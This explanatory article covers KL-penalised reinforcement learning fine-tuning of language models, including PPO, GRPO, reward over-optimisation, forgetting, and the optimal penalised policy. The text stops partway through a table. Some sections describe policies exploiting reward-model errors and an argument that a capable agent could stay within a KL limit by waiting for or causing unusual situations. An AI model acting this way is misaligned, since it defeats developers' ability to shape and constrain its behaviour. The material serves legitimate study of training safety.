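# The trade-off between stability and reward when reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models is constrained

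## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning is constrained

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning of a large language model comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL to make assistants more helpful and better at mathematics and programming. Without constraints, it can damage the model. *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RL from human feedback, lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among the symptoms. Developers therefore usually limit how far the model can move during training, most often by penalizing its divergence from an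 earlier copy of itself.

### The language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next in a text. It draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

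In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies this to text generation by treating the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy. Appending a given token to a given state always leads to the same next state, so all the randomness in a response comes from the model sampling each token. "Policy" therefore means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

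Each training cycle starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples responses to them, and the scoring procedure gives each response a number, the reward. A response that the policy never samples receives no score, however good it may be. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and the tokens of worse ones less probable. The updated policy responds to the next batch of prompts. In the style experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a run used two million responses in batches of 1,024, or roughly 1,950 cycles.

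### Two sources of reward

People can say which of two answers is better, but they cannot grade two million of them. The usual solution is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human (or AI) preferences and then does the scoring. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained the reward model with the loss

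$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores then estimates the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. It is only an estimate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data 69.6% of the time. The labellers themselves agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model can also go wrong in a more systematic way, when the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the comparisons.

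A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that the training loop stays the same, but he considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while true performance falls. The case for a constraint therefore looks different when the reward is verifiable.

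### KL divergence and its two directions

To limit how far a policy moves, one needs a measure of the distance between two distributions over responses. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions *P* and *Q* is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping *P* and *Q* can change the result, so KL divergence is not a true distance. In fine-tuning, the reference model is the copy of the language model against which the policy's drift is measured. Reverse KL puts the policy first and averages over the policy's samples, while forward KL puts the reference model first and averages over the reference model's samples.

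Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C. One policy has nearly stopped giving B, while another now gives C half the time.

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Policy that drops B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Policy that moves to C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

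For the policy that drops B, the two sums are:

$$\text{reverse: } 0.98 \ln\tfrac{0.98}{0.50} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.49} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.01} \approx 0.66 - 0.04 + 0 = 0.62$$

$$\text{forward: } 0.50 \ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.98} + 0.49 \ln\tfrac{0.49}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.01} \approx -0.34 + 1.91 + 0 = 1.57$$

The probability of B changes by a factor of 49 in both sums, but reverse KL weights that change by 0.01, because the policy now rarely produces B, while forward KL weights it by 0.49, because the reference model produces B about half the time. If the policy dropped B completely and gave the remainder to A, reverse KL would rise only to 0.68, while forward KL would be infinite. For the move to C, reverse KL weights the fifty-fold increase by about half, because the policy now produces C about half the time, while the increase barely affects forward KL. Reverse KL thus penalizes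 responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and forward KL penalizes the loss of responses that the reference model gives.

RL fine-tuning normally uses reverse KL, which is convenient because training already samples the policy's outputs to score them. Estimating the KL then only requires computing the probability of those samples under the policy and the reference model.

### The penalised objective

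The standard objective is the expected reward minus a charge for drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of training prompts, θ are the parameters of the policy π<sub>θ</sub>, *r* is the reward, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. The coefficient β determines how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised relative to reward. There is no penalty when β = 0, and a very large β keeps the policy very close to the reference model. For any positive β, the objective has an exact maximiser, which reweights the reference model's responses according to their reward.

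Training code rarely computes the KL divergence over all possible responses. It takes each sampled response and changes its reward to

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaging the logarithm over the policy's samples gives the reverse KL. In the example above, with β = 0.1, the policy that moved to C loses 0.39 of reward whenever it gives C. It gains 0.07 whenever it gives A, because it now produces A less often than the reference model does. C still scores higher than A after these adjustments if its original reward exceeds A's by more than about 0.46.

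How strongly a given β constrains the policy depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model so that its scores on the original model's outputs had a variance of 1. Their β of 0.1 for news summaries therefore subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of reward for each nat of divergence from the original model. For continuing a story in a cheerful style, they instead adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats. At that level, the policy's responses are, in geometric average, about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the original model, or about 1.5 times per token over a 24-token continuation.

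The reference model is usually the policy as it stood when RL began, so the divergence between the two starts at zero. In the summarisation and InstructGPT work, it was the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the initial base model or the SFT model as the typical choices, and Lambert adds that an earlier RL checkpoint can serve. The usual reference model is not updated and only supplies probabilities, but it requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

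### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms carry out most of the training runs at issue here. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each iteration the current policy generates a batch of samples. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of that policy, π<sub>old</sub>, and estimates for each action an advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. In language model training the expectation typically comes from an extra network, the value function. PPO then makes several passes over the same batch. The policy changes with each pass while the samples do not, so the algorithm weights each token's advantage by the ratio

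$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which equals 1 at the start of the iteration. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. At the end of the iteration the updated policy becomes the new π<sub>old</sub>.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

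$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If one response in a group of four scores 1 for being correct and the others score 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Every token in a response is given that response's advantage, and the ratio and clipping work as in PPO.

The InstructGPT recipe subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas the standard implementation of GRPO puts it directly in the loss (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025 edition). As a result, when every response in a prompt's group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt's only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference model.

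### Total drift and the size of each update

Both algorithms, as usually applied to language models, compare the policy with two frozen copies of the model. The KL penalty limits the policy's total drift from π<sub>ref</sub>, which normally stays the same for the whole run. Clipping limits each update by comparing the policy with π<sub>old</sub>, the model that generated the current samples. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, PPO replaced π<sub>old</sub> roughly 1,950 times, while π<sub>ref</sub> never changed.

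Clipping and the KL penalty guard against different problems. A policy can stay within the clipping range at every update and still end up very far from where it began, since small moves in a consistent direction add up. The KL penalty offers little protection against a single overly large update early in training, because the gradient of the divergence is zero where the policy and the reference model coincide. Researchers can also use one limit without the other. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, keeps clipping and omits the KL term. In 2026 Lambert described this as the general direction for models that act through tools, with regularisation now aimed more at drift from the sampling policy than at drift from a reference model.

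Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with a coefficient called β, but they measured it from π<sub>old</sub>, with π<sub>old</sub> first in the divergence, so it was another way to limit each update. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) likewise introduces PPO with a β-weighted KL penalty towards π<sub>old</sub>. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) uses π<sub>old</sub> for the pre-trained model, which most papers call π<sub>ref</sub>. Below, "KL penalty" always means the penalty for drift from the reference model.

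### Origin of the KL penalty

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences, because hand-written rewards are incomplete and earlier RL methods overwrote what a network had learned from data. An older algorithm, Ψ-learning, used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior, which limited each update. *Sequence Tutor* used a fixed copy of the pre-trained network instead, which limited total drift. It generated melodies and molecules, so the penalty predates the dialogue agents to which Lambert traces its first use. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) later applied the method to dialogue,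 training chat models on a fixed set of human conversations and penalising divergence from a pre-trained model.

Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO with the penalty to fine-tune GPT-2, a pre-trained language model with 774 million parameters, against a reward model trained on human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used the same method on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. InstructGPT then extended it to general instructions and to GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, applying the penalty at every token.

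When Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move further from the original model in their 2019 experiments, it earned more reward but its text became less natural. A tight constraint protects the quality of the text but can also keep the policy from reaching better responses.

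## What goes wrong without a constraint, and what a KL penalty prevents

A reward measures only part of what makes a response good. A check for the right answer doesn't measure grammar, and a reward model trained only on ordinary answers can score strange ones inaccurately. Unconstrained training can worsen whatever the reward doesn't measure. The fine-tuned model may produce less varied or incoherent text, exploit errors in the reward model, become less accurate on held-out problems, or lose earlier skills.

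### Narrow and incoherent text

A sparse reward gives one number for a response of several hundred tokens, and GRPO credits every token equally, including those that contributed nothing. If a correct solution happens to repeat a phrase or switch language halfway through, the update makes that behavior more likely too. Many of these effects cancel out over many samples, but batches are finite, and a reward for correctness does not push the policy back toward ordinary prose once it has drifted from it.

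Training can narrow the policy even without sampling noise. Suppose a model gives one correct response with probability 0.3, another correct response with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Correct responses earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If each response has its own logit *z* (the raw score from which the model computes its probability), gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the logits at the rate

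$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The factor π(y) means that the logit of the more common correct response initially grows three times as fast as that of the other. By the time the wrong response has fallen to 1%, the correct ones have probabilities of about 95% and 4%. Their ratio has gone from 3:1 to 24:1, although the reward never favoured one over the other. With a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, so the ratio of the two correct responses stays at 3:1.

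A KL penalty cannot give a model fluency it lacked at the start. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports that when PPO started from a pre-trained model without supervised fine-tuning, the model's language ability deteriorated severely, even though the recipe included a KL penalty. A numerical mismatch between the software that samples responses and the software that trains the model on them also causes some collapses.

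### Exploitation of reward-model errors

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this is useful.

Zheng and colleagues found this kind of error in their own reward model. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human judgments, it scored much longer answers higher, and many of those answers contained invented facts. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with standard PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve to match. The policy had settled into a few high-scoring patterns, which they call pattern collapse.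 More useful warning signs were growing divergence from the reference model, longer responses and falling perplexity, which meant that the policy assigned higher probability to the tokens it generated.

Zheng and colleagues then compared ways of steadying the training. Clipping the rewards or advantages helped for a while, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus (extra reward for keeping the next token uncertain) kept training stable for long. The entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings, so they recommended the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05 in their main comparison. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Their final recipe ran stably for 10,000 steps, but it also normalised rewards and pre-trained the value function, so the KL penalty was only partly responsible for the stability. They also prioritised stability over the best final performance.

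### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring exactly where true quality starts to fall would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of people. They defined true quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing.

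For PPO, the gain in gold reward closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where π<sub>init</sub> is the policy before RL and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e<sup>a/b − 1</sup>. The gain disappears entirely at *d* = e<sup>a/b</sup>, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The formula cannot hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

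Larger proxy models had a smaller *b* and almost the same *a*, so the policy could reach a higher KL before the gold reward began to fall. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, so policy size mattered less than one might expect.

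Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy, at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, on average half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy moving outside the reward model's training distribution, where proxy and gold reward are less closely related.

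"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" ran most of its experiments without a KL penalty. When it varied the coefficient, a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given KL. The proxy reward did improve, which widened the gap between the two scores. For the gold reward, the penalty acted like early stopping. The paper cautions that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and PPO's clipping was already slowing the drift in all its runs.

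This fits with the steadier training that Zheng and colleagues saw. A penalty can keep a long run from reaching the point where true quality falls, even if it produces no better responses than an unpenalised run does before that point. In that case, a developer who could reliably measure true quality could stop the unpenalised run before quality fell. Most developers have no reliable measure to check at every step, which is a practical reason to use the penalty.

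*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve beyond PPO to methods that train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without an explicit reward model. Correcting for response length did not eliminate it and may have made it worse.

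Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

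where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits how selective the policy can be, and the second reflects the fact that the comparisons carry no information about responses they do not include. Once *K* passes the second term, more drift cannot raise the ceiling but can still exploit the proxy's errors. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 6 nats and, with *p* = 1, raises the ceiling on reward by about 37%.

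Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label the data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln *M* (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels), but a fit to ln *M* itself reached 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They picked the highest-scoring of many sampled responses (best-of-*n* sampling) or reweighted the samples by score, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so these KL budgets do not carry over directly to RL.

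### Over-optimisation with verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards avoid the learned errors of a reward model, but the training reward can still differ from what the developer wants. The test may miss cases, and a model may reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. The model can also overfit, because the set of training problems is finite. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of the same effect, in which the score on a fixed sample is the proxy and performance on new cases is the goal.

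A policy trained many times on the same mathematics problems can raise its reward by memorising answers or by learning which kinds of answer tend to be right in that collection. If these habits displace a general method, held-out accuracy falls while training reward rises. Recovery also becomes harder, because the policy now rarely samples the general method, so training rarely reinforces it.

A KL penalty offers only partial protection here. It penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and a memorised answer may not be unlikely. If the reference model already gives that answer 10% of the time, a policy that gives it every time has a KL divergence of only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Testing on held-out problems is a more direct safeguard, since it can reveal the decline whether or not the policy has moved far from the reference model.

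The decline is also not inevitable without the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They rewarded only success or failure and used no KL penalty, and performance on held-out problems from each task improved.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly wanted to know what else these models lost. After training on each task, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming, and counted any drop as forgetting. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on the old benchmarks. With RL, the old scores stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning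 reached similar performance on the new task but lowered the old scores much more, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a problem small enough to train to convergence many times. They pre-trained a three-layer network to label images of clothing and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. Plotted against the forward KL from the original model, measured on the digit task, the drop in accuracy on clothing followed a single curve, and a quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL came close at 0.93, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

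The 0.96 figure comes from this toy problem. In the language-model runs, the same kind of fit gave 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves much more unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They also ran a more direct test on the toy problem, using supervised fine-tuning on the perfectly accurate labels that required the least KL. The network forgot even less than it did under RL, so the distribution it learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

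They attribute RL's advantage to on-policy sampling, in which the policy trains on its own current outputs. This training can only reinforce responses the policy already gives with some frequency, whereas supervised examples can shift it toward any response. On the science task, an on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This counts against the rival view that RL forgets less because it learns from mistakes.

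They also prove that, in a simplified setting with a right-or-wrong reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. In the example with two correct responses, that policy would give the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, at a reverse KL of 0.92 nats. The theorem describes an idealised procedure, since ordinary gradient ascent on the logits moves towards giving only the first response, at 1.20 nats. Both policies are much closer to the starting model than one trained only on examples of the rarer response, which is at 2.30 nats. So RL without a penalty may stay fairly close to the starting model and still lose most of its variety.

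Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give a more exact account for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Let *w* be the share of its outputs that belong to the old behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimises a forward KL from the new data. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the part of the loss that depends on *w* is

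$$\ln \frac{1}{1-w}$$

which is smallest at *w* = 0. The model abandons the old behaviour even if it already reproduces both perfectly, because every bit of probability it spends on the old one is wasted on the new data. For reverse KL towards a target that keeps a share α of the old behaviour, the corresponding term is

$$w \ln \frac{w}{\alpha} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

which is smallest at *w* = α. When the behaviours are well separated, learning the new one also barely distorts the old. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the disturbance shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between their means.

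This protection comes from a target that already includes the old behaviour. A KL penalty towards the reference model can supply such a target, but a task reward alone does not, so the result does not show that on-policy sampling is enough by itself. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that TTT-Discover, a near-on-policy method, can still collapse onto the higher-reward behaviour if its KL anchor is too weak. Finite batches can also miss the old behaviour entirely. If it makes up 1% of the samples, a batch of 128 will contain none of it about 28% of the time. Mixing in old examples, with suitable weights, prevents such gaps without changing the objective.

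The penalty also measures drift only on the prompts used for RL, so a skill those prompts never require can decay without increasing the penalty. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions, fell after PPO despite the KL penalty. Adding pre-training data to the RL stage made the drop smaller.

### Large rewards at almost no KL

All these uses of the penalty assume that a policy close to the reference model cannot do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. They write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the error.

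Suppose the proxy reward averages zero under the reference model and exceeds a high threshold *t* with the tiny probability *q*(*t*). Now build a policy that exceeds the threshold with probability *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Each of these rare responses earns more than *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the average reward. For large *t*, the KL cost is approximately

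$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

As *t* grows, the policy produces these responses less often, but each one earns more. What happens to the cost depends on how fast *q*(*t*) shrinks. With a heavy tail, ln(1/*q*(*t*)) grows more slowly than *t*, so the cost goes to zero. With an exponential tail it grows in step with *t*, and the cost stays near *c*. For *c* = 10, the exact sums are:

| Threshold *t* | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if *q*(*t*) = *t*<sup>−3</sup> | KL if *q*(*t*) = e<sup>−*t*</sup> |
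|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

The same construction works for any *c*, so with a heavy tail the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence is arbitrarily small. If the true value *V* is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model has almost the same average *V* as that model, despite its much higher proxy reward. Raising β does not rule this out, because the penalty multiplies a divergence that is already close to zero.

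The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the middle row of the table, the reference model produces a suitable response once in a billion samples. A run that samples a few million responses would probably never see one, unless smaller rewards led the policy there gradually. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the KL. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out this form of failure.

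Whether the argument applies to existing reward models depends on the tails of their reward distributions. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Scores for random token sequences were more ambiguous for Starling but looked normal for a smaller reward model. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against exploits that substantially raise Starling's reward at low KL divergence, though no search can cover every possible sequence, and future reward sources may have heavier tails.

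Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can then raise true value indefinitely, provided true value has no upper limit. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured shows that at least one of these conditions fails in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it is independence. They give an example in which mediocre responses have large but normally distributed errors, while very good and very bad responses have none. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting ever more strictly for proxy reward brings true value back to average.

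### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, raise an objection to the KL penalty that does not depend on the tails of the reward. The penalty measures the policy's distance from a model that predicts people, whereas developers want the policy to stay close to what a trusted person would do. The model is uncertain about situations unlike its training data. A careful Bayesian predictor has to leave some probability on behaviour that the person would never choose, especially if that behaviour is simple to describe.

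Suppose that after some unprecedented event the predictor gives a simple but harmful course of action a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always takes this course after the event has a KL divergence from the predictor of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which is less than the 10 or so that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short continuation. A capable agent could therefore stay within an ordinary KL limit by waiting for an unusual situation or causing one, even though the trusted person would have rejected the action.

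Cohen and colleagues derive this with algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a behaviour is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They accept that current systems are too weak to show the failure in its exact form, but present an experiment with a fine-tuned language model as evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose keeping the KL constraint but applying it relative to a more cautious imitator, which gives an action a substantial probability only when it is confident that the person it imitates would take it.

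## Why a penalty on drift lowers the reachable reward

Under a KL penalty, the best policy misses some reward whenever earning it would require too much drift from the reference model. The amount depends on the penalty coefficient β and on how often the reference model already produces good responses. An exact formula for the best policy combines both factors.

### The best policy under the penalty

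For a given prompt, multiply the reference model's probability of each response by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To check that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the penalised objective makes the reference model cancel out:

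$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that the maximiser is unique when the reward is bounded. A hard limit on the KL divergence leads to the same family of policies. As Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, β is then set so that the best policy's KL divergence equals the limit.

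In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) acts as the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. Penalised training then amounts to variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β in the same terms. When the penalty is strong, the reward is weak evidence and the update is small.

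On this reading, a fine-tuned model can fail because a poor reward or prior makes the posterior the wrong target, or because training does not get close to the posterior. Lowering β changes the target but does not make training better at reaching it.

The odds between two responses *a* and *b* show what the prior costs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

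Each extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e, or about 2.7. If the reference model gives *b* a million times as often as *a*, then *a* needs a reward 13.8β higher than *b*'s to become equally likely. At β = 0.1 that is 1.38, more than the difference between a right answer and a wrong one when rewards are 1 and 0. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan make this point about OAPL, a method that trains towards the same reweighting of a frozen reference model. They argue that it can preserve or reweight the kinds of behaviour the reference model already has, but cannot add new ones.

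A smaller β lets good responses become likely despite a low prior, but it also magnifies errors in the reward, since both the reward and its errors are multiplied by 1/β in the exponent. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the error multiplies that response's odds by about 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 0.1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) find that the gap between training on a true reward and training on an imperfect one grows as the penalty weakens.

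### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Let *q* be the probability that the reference model answers a given prompt correctly. Because *q* is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, it can be substantial even if each response is extremely unlikely.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a constraint on correct responses only, works out the best success rate under an ordinary penalty. The KL divergence splits into one part for how often the policy is right, another for how it divides probability among right answers, and a third for how it divides probability among wrong ones. Changing either division costs KL and earns nothing, so the best policy leaves both as they were. Only the success rate *z* remains to be chosen. For reverse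 KL, the problem is to maximise

$$z - \beta\left[ z \ln\frac{z}{q} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-q} \right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives logit *z* = logit *q* + 1/β, where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. With σ for the logistic function, the best success rate is

$$z_{\text{reverse}} = \sigma\!\left(\operatorname{logit} q + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

The same steps for forward KL lead to a quadratic equation with one admissible root:

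$$z_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1 - \beta + \sqrt{(\beta-1)^2 + 4\beta q}}{2}$$

Both rates lie strictly between *q* and 1 for any positive β. The table gives them for a problem the reference model solves one time in ten and for one it solves one time in a million.

| β | Reverse KL, *q* = 0.1 | Forward KL, *q* = 0.1 | Reverse KL, *q* = 0.000001 | Forward KL, *q* = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.000003 | 0.001 |
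| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.000007 | 0.50 |
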